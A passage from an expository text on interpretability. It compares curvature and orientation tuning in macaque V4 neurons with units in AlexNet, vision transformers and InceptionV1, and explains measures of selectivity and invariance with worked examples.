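A curvature of 0.2 is a broad convex curve, and a width of 171° means the curve's position around the object hardly matters. Both units therefore look like circle detectors. In photographs, Conv3-334 responded to many kinds of round objects, while Conv4-203 responded mainly to wheels.

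That doesn't mean Conv4-203 has memorised wheels. It also responded in an orderly way to plain white shapes, and the photographs that activate it most strongly show only the top of its response range. It may respond to circles in general, and more strongly to those with spokes or a tyre. The drawn shapes could not test for this preference because none had spokes.

The last layer, FC8, gives an even clearer reason for caution about r and TI. Each of its units gives the score for one of the 1,000 categories, so we know what it was trained to recognise. The unit for "red wolf" had an r of 0.73 and a TI of 0.91, and it responded best to shapes with a dip between upward points, much like a pair of ears. By r and TI, a unit trained to recognise a single kind of animal is at least as good a curvature detector as Conv3-334.

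Comparing response strengths suggests that the drawn shapes lack something the deeper units respond to. For the ten most APC-like units in each layer, the researchers divided each unit's strongest response to a photograph by its strongest response to a drawn shape. The average ratio was about 2 in Conv2 to Conv4, 4 to 5 in the next-to-last two layers, and more than 8 in FC8, so in the deepest layers the shapes produced responses only in the lower part of each unit's range. The researchers suggested that these units respond to several properties of a category, such as texture and colour as well as shape. By contrast, two units in Conv4 responded more strongly to the large white disc than to any of the 50,000 photographs, as we'd expect from units that detect bright circles.

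The same doubt applies to the monkey cells that inspired the experiment. Pospisil and colleagues asked whether V4 cells that seem to encode curvature might also need the texture or colour of a limited set of objects that matter to the monkey. A recording session with a few hundred plain shapes can't show whether they do. *Natural shape features facilitate object representation in cortical area V4*, a conference abstract, describes a decoding experiment that identified natural shapes from V4 activity about twice as accurately as synthetic shapes without natural cues, which adds some reason for caution.

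The APC model may also be too simple. It keeps only the best-matching element of a shape, so it can't represent a part that suppresses the cell. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells*, dropped the assumption that one Gaussian describes a cell's preference. In their model, V4 cells combined several parts of a shape from across the receptive field, and some parts lowered the response about as much as others raised it.

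### The reviewers' objection

The journal eLife published its reviewers' comments alongside the paper. The reviewers thought the analysis was solid but that the study "has to work out the way that it did". They reasoned that object borders matter for vision and that both monkeys and AlexNet had adapted to natural images, so both should respond to curved borders. They also expected position invariance, since engineers designed convolutional networks to have it.

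Pospisil and colleagues replied that the untrained network had the same architecture but much less invariance, so the architecture alone could not explain the result. They also argued that if the experiment had found no match, critics could have called that unsurprising too, because the two systems were so different. The monkeys had grown up in an animal colony and had probably never seen most of AlexNet's categories, while AlexNet had no feedback connections and no body to handle objects with.

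The reply about invariance seems right to me. The reviewers have a stronger case on border tuning, because there was already plenty of evidence that intermediate visual areas respond to curved borders. But we can't infer much about any one unit from a general expectation about the network. Only some of the units that fitted the curvature model also kept their preferences when the shapes moved, and only a minority still looked like boundary detectors once the researchers had examined the photographs. Nobody could have predicted from the architecture that Conv2-113 would fail and Conv3-334 would do better.

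### Gratings in vision transformers

Many newer vision networks are transformers, which cut an image into square patches and let information pass between all the patches in every layer. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) adapted the physiologist's approach to transformers. They tested responses to orientation, using gratings that fade out towards the edges. Their 720 images combined 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four phases (shifts of the stripes).

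In a transformer, it is less obvious what counts as a unit. Mohan and colleagues tested individual neurons and also the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use these features because they often have clearer meanings than single neurons. For each layer, the team trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on 256 photographs, randomly rotated so that the vertical and horizontal lines common in photographs would not dominate. They did not use the gratings in this training.

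To score a unit, they subtracted its lowest response from the whole tuning curve and computed

OSI = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ).

This orientation selectivity index treats each response as an arrow and measures how closely the arrows align. Each arrow points at twice the grating's angle because a grating looks the same after half a turn. If the responses at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° are 3, 1, 0 and 1, the arrows for 45° and 135° cancel and the index is 3/5, or 0.6.

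They scored each unit at the stripe width that gave it the highest index. Picking the best of five widths makes a high index more likely by chance, so their control shuffled the orientation labels at all five widths and also kept the highest index each time. A unit counted as selective if fewer than 5% of shuffles gave an index at least as high as its own.

However, a unit can count as orientation-selective on this index even though orientation hardly affects it. Responses of 100.3, 100.1, 100 and 100.1 also give 0.6, because subtracting the minimum removes the large constant part. Networks have no noise to hide such small differences, and with 36 orientations even a tiny, smooth variation can score higher than the shuffled versions.

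Comparing the results with those from an untrained network also helps. One large transformer had more selective neurons in its early and middle layers after training than with random weights, but fewer in its deep layers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related problem in language models, where automatic interpretability scores for sparse autoencoder features were sometimes similar in trained and randomised networks.

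Mohan and colleagues compared transformers and found that the training method had the strongest effect on orientation selectivity. Selective features typically had tuning curves with a half-width of 15° to 40°, similar to those of V1 cells. A linear readout of a whole layer could recover orientation with a score above 95%, even in layers where orientation no longer dominated the overall pattern of activity. A layer can therefore carry information about orientation without having many units that specialise in it.

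The main difficulty for a claim about a single feature is that the responses were averaged over all patches and then combined as a root mean square over the four phases. This gives one clean curve per unit, but it removes position and phase from the data, so the curve can't show whether the feature was invariant to either. Gratings also can't rule out that a unit has memorised a striped object. A unit that had memorised zebras might prefer stripes at one orientation, just as the macaque cell that seemed to prefer a hand may have responded to the pattern of the fingers.

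*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used drawings of curves at many angles to test sparse autoencoder features in a transformer. In the second layer, it found features that each preferred a particular angle and together covered the full circle. In the first layer, however, a feature for L-shaped corners responded only when the corner lined up with the grid of patches, and not when the same corner fell across several patches. Averaging over patches can hide this dependence on alignment.

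## Changing fill, colour and other irrelevant properties

Every shape in the AlexNet experiment was solid white, so a unit that seemed to detect a curved boundary might also have needed the white area inside it. An experimenter can check this by showing the unit only the outlines of the same shapes. If the unit detects curvature, its response also shouldn't depend much on colour, texture, size or position, which can be tested by changing each one and seeing whether the unit still prefers the same shapes.

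### What changes when a shape becomes an outline

A solid disc and a thin ring of the same size have the same outer boundary, so a unit that detects boundary curvature should respond to both. But the inside of the ring matches the background, and the ring contains much less light. If the shapes are brighter than the background, brightness rises once from left to right across the left side of the disc, while across the left side of the ring it rises and then falls again a few pixels later. The direction of such a change is called the edge's polarity. A filter that gives a positive output for a rise and a negative one for a fall may respond strongly to the disc and hardly at all to the ring.

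A unit that has memorised balls and coins would probably respond weakly to a thin ring, but so would a unit that detects curved surfaces of every kind. A weak response to outlines therefore shows that the unit needs more than a boundary to respond strongly, but is not in itself evidence of memorisation.

### Tuning invariance and response invariance

A unit that responds half as strongly to every outline as to the matching filled shape has tuning invariance, as unit X did when the shapes moved. It lacks response invariance, which means that the responses stay the same size. *Contour Curvature As an Invariant Code for Objects in Visual Area V4* (El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy, 2016) requires only tuning invariance when the size of a shape varies. Tuning invariance is usually enough for a claim about what a unit detects, because the weaker form of the general-detector equation lets nuisance factors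 scale the responses.

To compare a neuron's responses to filled shapes and outlines, Popovkina (2017), in *Neural encoding of object properties and task-dependent changes*, used two numbers. One is the ordinary correlation r between the two sets of responses. The other is the relative range

ρ = AAD(outlines) / AAD(filled shapes),

where AAD, the average absolute deviation, is the average distance of the responses from their own mean. If ρ is below 1, the responses vary less among outlines than among filled shapes.

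For example, suppose two units both give 10, 20, 30 and 40 to four filled shapes, but respond differently to the outlines:

| | Filled (both units) | Outlines, unit A | Outlines, unit B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape 1 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Shape 2 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Shape 3 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Shape 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| AAD | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| r with filled | | 1 | 0 |
| ρ | | 0.5 | 0.75 |

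Only unit A keeps its preferences when the fill is removed. Both units' responses to the outlines average 12.5, so an experimenter who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that fill affects the units equally. The relative range is also misleading on its own, since unit B's ρ is closer to 1.

Even r and ρ together don't establish response invariance. If the responses to four filled shapes are 10, 20, 30 and 40, outline responses of 30, 40, 50 and 60 would give r = 1 and ρ = 1 although each is 20 higher, so the experimenter also has to compare the means. Also, r can fall below 1 when the order of preference is unchanged. For outline responses of 1, 2, 3 and 40, r is about 0.80, but Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order, is 1.

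### Scores for units in artificial networks

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, defined similar measures for convolutional networks (CNNs) that classify both an object's category and the direction from which the camera sees it. They arranged each unit's average activations in a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint, and scaled them to lie between 0 and 1. An invented unit might have this grid:

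| | Front | Side | Rear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bus | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Tank | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The unit's preferred category is the row with the highest average, here "car". If â is the average of that row and ā is the average of all the other cells, the selectivity score is

S = (â − ā) / (â + ā) = (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6.

The invariance score is 1 minus the range of activations within the preferred row:

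I = 1 − (1.0 − 0.6) = 0.6.

The same calculation on columns gives the unit's selectivity for viewpoint, about 0.23. This is lower than 0.6, so the unit counts as a category neuron, and its specialisation score, √(S × I), is also 0.6. A unit needs both selectivity and invariance to score highly. A unit that outputs 1 for every image has perfect invariance but no selectivity, so it scores 0.

The invariance score measures response invariance, and only for the preferred category. If every activation halved between the front and rear views, the score could be as low as 0.5 even though the unit's category preferences hadn't changed. If the bus and the tank swapped places in the unit's ranking, the score would stay the same. It therefore suits a unit that supposedly detects one category, while r is better for a unit with a graded tuning curve.

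### Fill in 43 V4 neurons

Popovkina recorded from 43 V4 neurons in two macaques. Each neuron received the 362 filled shapes that Pospisil and colleagues later used on AlexNet, plus an outline of each one, two to four pixels thick. Four neurons illustrate the range of results:

| Neuron | r | ρ | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 | Same preferences, weaker responses to outlines |
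| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | Selective among filled shapes, weak responses to outlines |
| 3 | 0.12 | 2.67 | Selective among outlines, weak responses to filled shapes |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.99 | Similar range for both, but different preferences |

Neuron 1 comes close to pure tuning invariance. When Popovkina fitted the curvature model separately to its two sets of responses, both fits gave a shallow concave curve on the right as the preferred feature. Neuron 4 is like unit B in the invented example. Its responses to filled shapes reveal almost nothing about which outlines it prefers, even though its ρ of 0.99 looks like perfect invariance.

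Neuron 1 was unusual. The median r was 0.16, and only four of the 43 neurons had an r above 0.5. The relative range went from 0.2 to 2.67, with a median of 0.69, and 33 neurons had a wider range of responses to filled shapes than to outlines. Popovkina sorted the neurons into groups, using boundaries that the dissertation acknowledges are arbitrary:

| Group | Neurons |
| --- | --- |
| Similar preferences for both (r above 0.4) | 8 |
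| Fill-preferring (lower r, ρ below 0.7) | 19 |
| Outline-preferring (lower r, ρ of 1.4 or more) | 6 |
| Lower r, similar range for both | 10 |

Most neurons in the last group responded well to nearly everything and had little shape preference to lose. The fill-preferring neurons are more informative. On filled shapes, the curvature model fitted them about as well as it fitted the eight neurons that kept their preferences, with median correlations of 0.47 and 0.50. An experimenter using only filled shapes could not have told the two groups apart by how well the model fitted.

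Noise probably lowers the correlations. If it made up 42% of the variance in both sets of responses, as Pasupathy and Connor estimated for their V4 cells, a neuron with perfect tuning invariance would have a measured r of about 0.58. The median of 0.16 is far below that. But noise makes up more of the variance for neurons that barely respond to outlines, so a low r may mean only that there was little signal.

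Popovkina also tested whether the neurons were simply responding to the amount of light. When the outlines were made twice as thick, only 2 of 20 neurons showed the change this explanation predicts in the relation between their responses to filled shapes and to outlines. This makes a preference for more light less likely, although a doubled outline still has far less light than most filled shapes. Spatial frequency, the fineness of the detail in an image, may also influence the responses. Filled shapes have more coarse structure than outlines, and neurons with receptive fields far from the centre of gaze tend to prefer coarse structure. All the neurons with receptive fields more than 4° from the centre had a ρ below 0.59.

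### Why a boundary model predicted the wrong result

Before this experiment, a leading model of shape selectivity in V4 was HMax, which has four stages. Filters in the first stage respond to edges at four orientations. Each second-stage unit takes the maximum over filters with the same orientation but slightly different positions and opposite polarities. Each third-stage unit computes a weighted sum of some of these outputs, which makes it a flexible template for a shape. The last stage takes the maximum over copies of that template at nearby positions.

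Taking the maximum over opposite polarities discards which side of an edge is brighter, so the later stages receive much the same input from a filled shape as from its outline. Popovkina fitted HMax to neuron 1's responses to filled shapes and used it to predict the responses to outlines. The model predicted an r of 0.87, close to the neuron's 0.91, but a ρ of 1.16 instead of 0.59. Across all 43 neurons, the fitted models had an average r of 0.85, while the neurons themselves averaged 0.23.

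Fitting HMax to both kinds of shape at once didn't solve the problem. The refitted model still predicted an r of 0.69 for neuron 2, whose real r was 0.25. Popovkina then tried keeping the two polarities separate in the second stage, which brought neuron 2's predicted r down to 0.40. Another version kept the original treatment of polarity but added filters with no preferred orientation, which respond to patches of surface. For neuron 2, the correlation between predicted and real responses rose from 0.57 in the original model to 0.79 with separate polarities and 0.76 with surface filters. Both versions fitted the 43 neurons significantly better than the original, and the one with surface filters fitted slightly better than the other. Either change could explain how information about the interior reaches V4, and the experiment doesn't show which one the brain uses.

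HMax also shows that a template matcher can be almost unaffected by an irrelevant property. A cup-rim template built on HMax's early stages would also match an outline of a cup rim, so a high correlation (r) between responses to filled and outline shapes doesn't rule out memorisation.

### Five kinds of fill

An outline removes a shape's whole interior at once, so it doesn't show which part of the interior mattered. Some neurons may respond to the boundary and its immediate surroundings, while others respond to whatever lies at the centre of the receptive field. *Neural Encoding of Edge and Surface Properties in Macaque Visual Area V4*, a 2026 master's thesis from the University of Washington, tried to separate these possibilities with five versions of each shape: a solid fill, two fills with interiors blurred to different degrees, a single outline and a double outline. The double outline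 adds a smaller copy of the contour inside the first, which brings lines closer to the centre without filling the shape. A neuron that samples the centre may therefore respond to it more as it would to a filled shape, while one that relies on boundaries should respond as it would to a single outline.

The thesis reports on 154 neurons from one macaque, tested with 73 combinations of shape and rotation. Fill type clearly affected the responses of 69 neurons, of which 33 preferred filled shapes and 27 preferred outlines. Most of the 69 responded to the double outline in a way that was closer to their response to the single outline than to any filled version, which suggests that they relied mainly on the boundary. A substantial minority showed the opposite pattern.

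These 69 neurons were selected because fill changed their responses, so they lack response invariance by definition. Many still had some tuning invariance. Five fill types make ten possible pairs, and 73.9% of the neurons had significantly similar shape preferences for at least one pair. That standard is lenient, because if each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive and the comparisons were independent, about 40% of neurons with no consistency would still meet it. The 34.8% of neurons that were consistent across all ten pairs are more convincing evidence of tuning invariance. Another 26.1% were consistent across none.

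The thesis describes shape tuning as "broadly preserved", while Popovkina concluded that most neurons respond differently to filled shapes and outlines, but the results differ less than these descriptions do. In the thesis, the average rank correlation between filled and outlined versions was 0.346, which is higher than Popovkina's average r of 0.23 but still modest. The difference between the two figures doesn't mean much, because they use different correlations and different selections of neurons. The thesis also studied only one monkey, and another might have different proportions of each type of neuron.

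### Colour and contrast polarity

Many V4 neurons fire strongly for some colours and weakly for others, so physiologists often choose a colour for each neuron before studying its shape preferences. Popovkina did this too, sometimes by testing 25 colours at three or four brightness levels. The values of r and ρ therefore describe each neuron in one favourable colour. Pospisil and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bushnell and Pasupathy as evidence that curvature-tuned V4 cells keep their shape preferences across a range of colours. If so, these cells have tuning invariance without response invariance.

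In a second experiment, Popovkina compared neurons' responses while a monkey passively looked at coloured shapes and while it had to tell shapes apart. In most neurons, the task changed the responses by an amount that depended on the shape and colour of the stimulus. Shape and colour preferences measured during passive viewing may therefore not hold exactly when the animal is using what it sees, a problem that AlexNet doesn't have.

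A neuron can pass a fill test and still be sensitive to brightness. Popovkina measured the colour and brightness preferences of six neurons that had similar preferences for filled shapes and outlines. The brightness contrast between shape and background significantly affected five of them.

Reversing the contrast, for example by drawing black shapes on white, leaves the boundary and the filled area unchanged but reverses the polarity of every edge. AlexNet's unit Conv3-020 shows how much this can matter. It fitted the curvature model reasonably well (r = 0.68) and had a high translation invariance of 0.90. Pospisil and colleagues found that in photographs, the upper borders of bright things such as flames activated it most, while the upper borders of dark things, often dark hair, suppressed it. The white shapes could not have revealed this preference. Because the photographs also differed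 in many other ways, a controlled test would need the same shapes in both polarities.

Reversing the contrast also helps to separate polarity from the side on which an object lies. *Columnar processing of border ownership in primate visual cortex* describes neurons in V2 and V4 that respond differently to an identical edge depending on which object it belongs to. For a vertical edge, there are four cases:

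| | Object on the left of the edge | Object on the right of the edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brighter on the left | Bright object, dark background | Dark object, bright background |
| Brighter on the right | Dark object, bright background | Bright object, dark background |

With white shapes on black, as in the AlexNet experiment, the brighter side is always the object's side. An experimenter also needs dark shapes to find out whether a unit responds to the brighter side or to the object's side.

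### Texture

Kim, Bair and Pasupathy (2019), in *Neural Coding for Shape and Texture in Macaque Area V4*, tested 43 neurons with every combination of three shapes and ten textures. One shape was always a circle, and the others were a shape that the neuron responded to strongly and one that it responded to weakly. They averaged each neuron's responses over textures to get its shape tuning S(s), averaged over shapes to get its texture tuning T(t), and tested whether the two could predict the full table:

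R(s, t) ∝ S(s) × T(t).

Predictions from the product had an average correlation of 0.90 with the measured responses. If those predictions were exact, a neuron's relative preferences among shapes would be the same for every texture (perfect tuning invariance). A neuron could seem insensitive to texture if the experimenter varied texture only on a shape that evokes a weak response, because texture would then only scale a small response. One neuron's preference for fine textures was visible only with its preferred shape.

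This looks much more like invariance than Popovkina's results do. One likely reason is that a textured shape still has an interior, unlike an outline. The test with three shapes was also easier, because two of them were at opposite ends of a neuron's preferences. A neuron can keep responding more to its preferred shape than to one it hardly responds to without keeping the order of 362 shapes. When one factor has a much larger effect than the other, the product will also correlate well with the responses even if it describes the smaller effect badly.

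In a larger sample of 101 neurons, 42 fitted the curvature model well and 27 fitted a model based on texture properties such as coarseness, but only six fitted both. Texture is therefore a nuisance factor for some V4 neurons, but for others it is the property of interest and shape is the nuisance factor. Bian and colleagues, whose digital twin covers a map of V4, propose that neurons for geometric shape and neurons for surface appearance form separate clusters there.

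### Size

Enlarging a shape changes its curvature, so size isn't a neutral factor when testing a curvature detector. A circle with twice the radius, for example, has half the curvature. A neuron that measures absolute curvature should therefore change its preferred shape as the shapes grow, while one that measures curvature relative to the object's size should keep the same preference. Both could be general feature detectors, so the experimenter has to decide which kind of curvature is being tested before counting a change in preference as a failure.

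El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy tested 80 V4 neurons with shapes that differed mainly in the sharpness of one projection or indentation, typically at four sizes from 0.4 to 1 times the width of the receptive field. They fitted the curvature model at one size and used it to predict responses at the others, assuming that the neuron was tuned either to absolute curvature or to curvature relative to the shape's size. Relative curvature gave significantly better predictions for 58 neurons and absolute curvature for 10, leaving 12 unclassified.

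Enlarging a shape also moves its point away from the centre, which could itself have changed the neurons' preferences. A control experiment therefore used shapes of one size, presented at the positions where the points of larger and smaller shapes had been. Two example neurons that seemed to measure absolute curvature kept their preferences, so the change in size was the more likely cause of the earlier changes in preference.

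They also calculated a separability index for each neuron's table of responses to shapes and sizes. A method called singular value decomposition splits the table into a sum of simpler tables, each the product of a list for shapes and a list for sizes. The index is

σ₁² / Σσᵢ²,

where σᵢ measures the contribution of the i-th simple table. It is 1 if a single product explains everything, and the median neuron scored 0.97.

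That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Unit B in the invented example also has an index of about 0.93, even though its preferences for filled shapes and outlines had a correlation of 0. All the responses are positive, so their shared average counts as a common pattern even when the preferences are unrelated. The comparison between the two curvature hypotheses is stronger evidence, because it tests predictions about how the preferences change.

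### Position at coarse and fine scales

In AlexNet, Conv2-113 kept responding strongly when the shapes moved, but its preferences among them changed. Some V4 neurons pass a basic test of preferences but fail a more detailed one. Earlier physiologists often used a basic test, comparing only a neuron's best and worst stimuli at several positions. Suppose a neuron gives responses of 10, 7, 4 and 1 to four shapes at one position and 5, 2, 8 and 1 at another. The neuron still responds more to the original best shape than to the original worst, 5 versus 1, but it now responds most to the third shape, and the correlation between positions is only about 0.24.

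Nandy, Sharpee and colleagues (2013), in *The Fine Structure of Shape Tuning in Area V4*, looked for such changes by presenting short contours at 25 positions across each neuron's receptive field. Each contour consisted of three linked bars, and the contours ranged from a straight line to a C. They recorded from 93 neurons in two macaques, and 80 of the neurons were selective for shape.

As in the earlier work, neurons generally responded more to their best contour than to their worst one wherever these appeared. But the full pattern of preferences was stable mainly in neurons that preferred straight or gently curved contours. Neurons that preferred strong curves still tended to prefer them at other positions, but often ones facing in a different direction. The measurements were about equally reliable for both groups, so noise doesn't explain the difference.

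One neuron's apparent preference for C shapes was at least partly due to where the shapes lay in its receptive field, which is a reason for caution about curvature tuning in general. At one location, a model based only on the neuron's sensitivity at each position predicted its responses with a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.22 for a model based only on orientation. The neuron responded most when the ends of the contour fell inside its receptive field. Near the edge of the field, the ends of a bent contour could fall inside when those of a straight one could not.

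In El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy's control, by contrast, the preferred sharpness changed little with position in most of the 39 neurons that preferred projections. One experiment used closed shapes and the other used separate contours. The control also measured sharpness at each neuron's best rotation, so it could have missed a change in the preferred direction. Some neurons may therefore have position-invariant tuning for how sharp a curve is but not for which way it faces.

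### Varying several properties together

A unit might respond well to black outlines and to red filled shapes but not to red outlines. An experimenter who starts with black filled shapes and changes one property at a time would miss this, because red outlines differ from them in both fill and colour. Crossing the factors, which means testing combinations of their values, avoids this problem.

Testing every combination of properties quickly increases the number of images. With three fills, four colours, three sizes and five positions, each shape has 180 versions, but changing one property at a time requires only 12. For 20 shapes, that is 3,600 images against 240. A network can easily process all of them, but at half a second per presentation and five presentations per image, a monkey would need two and a half hours for the full set and ten minutes for the smaller one. Physiologists therefore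 combine only a few properties or use only a few shapes, as Kim and colleagues did.

The usual way to analyse such data is a two-way analysis of variance, which estimates the effect of each factor and their interaction, meaning how much the effect of one depends on the value of the other. An interaction can appear even when tuning invariance holds. Unit A's responses to the outlines are exactly half its responses to the filled shapes, so removing the fill lowers the response by 5 for the first shape and by 20 for the fourth. Adding the effects of shape and fill can't reproduce this pattern, so the analysis will show an interaction, although the order of preference hasn't changed. It therefore helps to fit a product as well as a sum, or to correlate the responses directly. In most of Kim and colleagues' neurons, the product fitted better.

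Madan and colleagues crossed category and viewpoint during training as well as testing. They kept certain combinations out of training, such as one car model seen from the side, but the network still saw that model from other directions and other models from the side. They trained networks on different numbers of the remaining combinations, using the same number of images each time. With more combinations, accuracy fell slightly on new images of familiar combinations and rose substantially on combinations the network had never seen.

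Networks whose units had higher specialisation scores also did better on the unseen combinations. This supports the idea that units with one preferred property and little sensitivity to the other help a network generalise, although a correlation across networks doesn't prove that the units caused the improvement. The design tests only new pairings of familiar values. A network that recognises a car from a new side has still seen that car in training, and its units may respond quite differently to a kind of vehicle that wasn't in the training set.

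## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: a full investigation

Most of the experiments so far applied one or two tests to many units. In 2020 a team at OpenAI instead applied nearly every available test to ten units of InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) outlined the case that these units detect curves. The full study followed later that year, and Nick Cammarata did much of the work. The team had expected to understand the ten units in a week, but spent months on them.

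The units belong to a layer called mixed3b, or 3b for short, and are numbered, as in 3b:379. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit at its own orientation. The team chose curves because they are only slightly more complex than edges, and almost everyone accepts that networks have edge detectors. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units are close enough to the pixels that a researcher can trace their inputs back to them. Several methods came from neuroscience. In 2019, the vision scientist Brian Wandell had pressed the team about not using tuning curves and about the importance of studying neurons in families.

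### Four separate claims

Two people who disagree about whether a neuron "detects curves" may not be disagreeing about the same thing, so the team split the description into four claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causality | Curves activate the unit, not something that often accompanies them | Feature visualisation, attribution |
| Generality | The unit responds to curves of many radii, and colour, brightness and texture hardly matter | Drawn curves |
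| Purity | The unit has no second, unrelated function | Photographs from the whole range of activations |
| Family | Together the units cover every orientation | Rotated photographs, drawn curves |

Of the four claims, only generality distinguishes a detector from a memoriser. Ten units that had each memorised the same few round objects at a different rotation could satisfy the other three claims.

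Feature visualisation is mostly evidence for causality and purity. Every image optimised for these units contained a curve, even when the team added a term that rewarded variety. If a unit had responded just as strongly to something else, that would probably have appeared at least once. But optimising images for a template unit would also have produced curves, so the images aren't strong evidence of generality.

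### Unit 3b:379 on photographs

Some of the experiments needed a lot of manual work, so the team focused on one unit, 3b:379. They recorded its value before the ReLU on ImageNet patches the size of its receptive field. The average was about −200, and only 11% of the values were positive. Among the positive values, frequency fell exponentially with size, so strong activations were very rare.

They then sampled images at random from every level of activation, which avoids the usual problem of looking only at the top of the ranking:

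| Sum before the ReLU | Typical images |
| --- | --- |
| Strongly positive | Curves close to the unit's preferred orientation |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly misaligned or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images with no arc, some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° off |

The bottom row would not be visible in the unit's output after the ReLU, but it is useful evidence that curves facing the wrong way lower the sum more than images with no curve at all.

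Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each 100-unit band of activation. An image counted as a curve if an arc near the preferred orientation spanned most of its width, and as an imperfect curve if that arc had at least one significant defect. The other two labels were "opposing curve", for arcs more than 45° from the preferred orientation, and "unrelated". The labels separated cleanly by activation, and most of the images with strong activations were curves.

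However, strong activations are so rare that they barely affect a count of the cases in which the unit is active. The team therefore also weighted each activation by its size. An activation of 500 at 0.4% of positions then counts as much as an activation of 50 at 4% of positions, because each adds 2 to the unit's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's expected activation.

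The other 45% comes from images that Cammarata had not labelled as either. The team attributed this share to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. Labelling errors are plausible, because Cammarata began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves and could no longer be sure which faint ones were real. Even so, 55% is modest support for purity, and it depends on labels from one person who already had a hypothesis about the unit.

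The photographs were even less informative about curves that the unit misses. The unit is inactive at 89% of positions. If a labeller mistook 1% of those images for curves, the errors would make up almost 0.9% of all positions and could easily outnumber the clear curves. For this reason the team didn't report what share of curves the unit detects. That share would have been the most useful figure for telling a memoriser from a detector, because the two differ in which curves fail to activate them.

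### What activates the unit in a photograph of a clock

Many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks. To find out whether the curve or some other part of the clock was responsible, the team used attribution, which divides a unit's activation among its inputs. If the units in the previous layer, 3a, have activations aᵢ, and wᵢ are the weights that connect them to 3b:379, the sum before the ReLU is

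s = b + Σ wᵢaᵢ,

where b is a constant. Each product wᵢaᵢ is the contribution of one input. Suppose b is −200, the inputs that respond to the clock's rim contribute 600, and those that respond to its numerals contribute 30. The sum is 430. Without the numerals it would be 400, provided the rim inputs stayed the same, so a plain plate with the same rim would activate the unit almost as strongly.

A list of contributions from hundreds of channels is hard to read, so the team turned each list into a picture by optimising an image to activate the 3a units in proportion to their contributions. Another version used absolute values to also include features that had lowered the sum. The pictures showed that the activation came from curves in the photographs rather than other things in them. They also showed faint curves in some of the images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated.

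This is good evidence against the idea that 3b:379 needs a whole clock, but one weakness is that the equation treats the unit as a direct sum of 3a activations. The curve units are in a branch of the network with an intermediate step that has its own ReLU, and *Zoom In* acknowledges that multiplying the weights together ignores this step.

The faint curves are also less convincing than the clocks. The pictures show whatever the 3a units respond to, and many of the 3a units that feed 3b:379 are early curve detectors. A picture built from their contributions will tend to look like a curve even if the photograph contained only noise that activated them. Attribution can therefore show which of a clock's visible parts matters, but it can't determine whether an ambiguous image contains a curve.

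### Drawn curves and angles

To test generality, the team wrote a program that draws curves at any orientation and radius, much as physiologists had done for V4. The best drawings activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs. In AlexNet's last layers, plain shapes had reached only the lower part of each unit's range, but a bare arc is enough to make a curve unit respond very strongly.

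A heat map of activation against orientation and curvature was triangular, because a unit responded to tight curves over a wider range of orientations than to gentle ones. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians, so an arc 60 pixels long turns through about 29° if its radius is 120 pixels, 57° if it is 60 and 115° if it is 30. A tight arc therefore covers more orientations than a gentle arc of the same length, and is more likely to include a stretch that suits the unit.

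The units also responded partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. To test whether they responded to any shape with lines in the right direction, as AlexNet's Conv2-113 did, the team drew angles, which have two straight arms and no curve. A unit responded when either arm lined up with the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. The team then rounded the corner in steps until the angle became an arc, and the activation increased at each step. Neither the second arm nor the rounding would have increased the activation of a unit that responded only to the direction of one line.

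The angles rule out a simpler feature, but they aren't direct evidence about memorisation. The bare arcs are stronger evidence against it, because they produced responses over a wide range of radii with no numerals, handles or tyres attached. A unit that had memorised only a few objects would have to ignore all of that surface detail to respond to them.

The team also varied fill and colour, and reported that neither made much difference. They gave no measure of the difference, such as Popovkina's correlation and relative range, so we can't tell whether the units have response invariance or only tuning invariance. However, Olah and colleagues write that the units prefer different colours on the two sides of a curve, and the optimised images have opposite hues there. Presumably the units respond to many pairs of colours, but more strongly when the two colours contrast.

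Another preference may be connected to familiar objects. Short lines at right angles to a curve slightly increase the units' activation, an effect the team called combing. One of their explanations is that many curves in the modern world have such lines, for example the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. If so, the objects in the training photographs have influenced the curve units, though plain arcs still activate them very strongly. Combing also appears in networks trained on photographs of places, but this doesn't show whether objects cause it, because streets and rooms contain wheels and clocks too. The team also considered that combing might just be a side effect of a convenient way to build curve detectors, and did not clearly favour any of the explanations.

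### Small changes with large effects

Thin streaks ran through the triangles in the heat maps, where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team concluded that the curve units are fragile. Since the drawings varied only those two properties, they expected that changing individual pixels would produce even worse cases.

The streaks do depart from the general-detector equation, because two nearly identical curves should get nearly identical responses. But they don't look like signs of memorisation, since the edge detectors in the network's second layer have the same problem and nobody thinks those memorise objects. One possible cause is the pixel grid, because a slight rotation changes which pixels a thin line covers.

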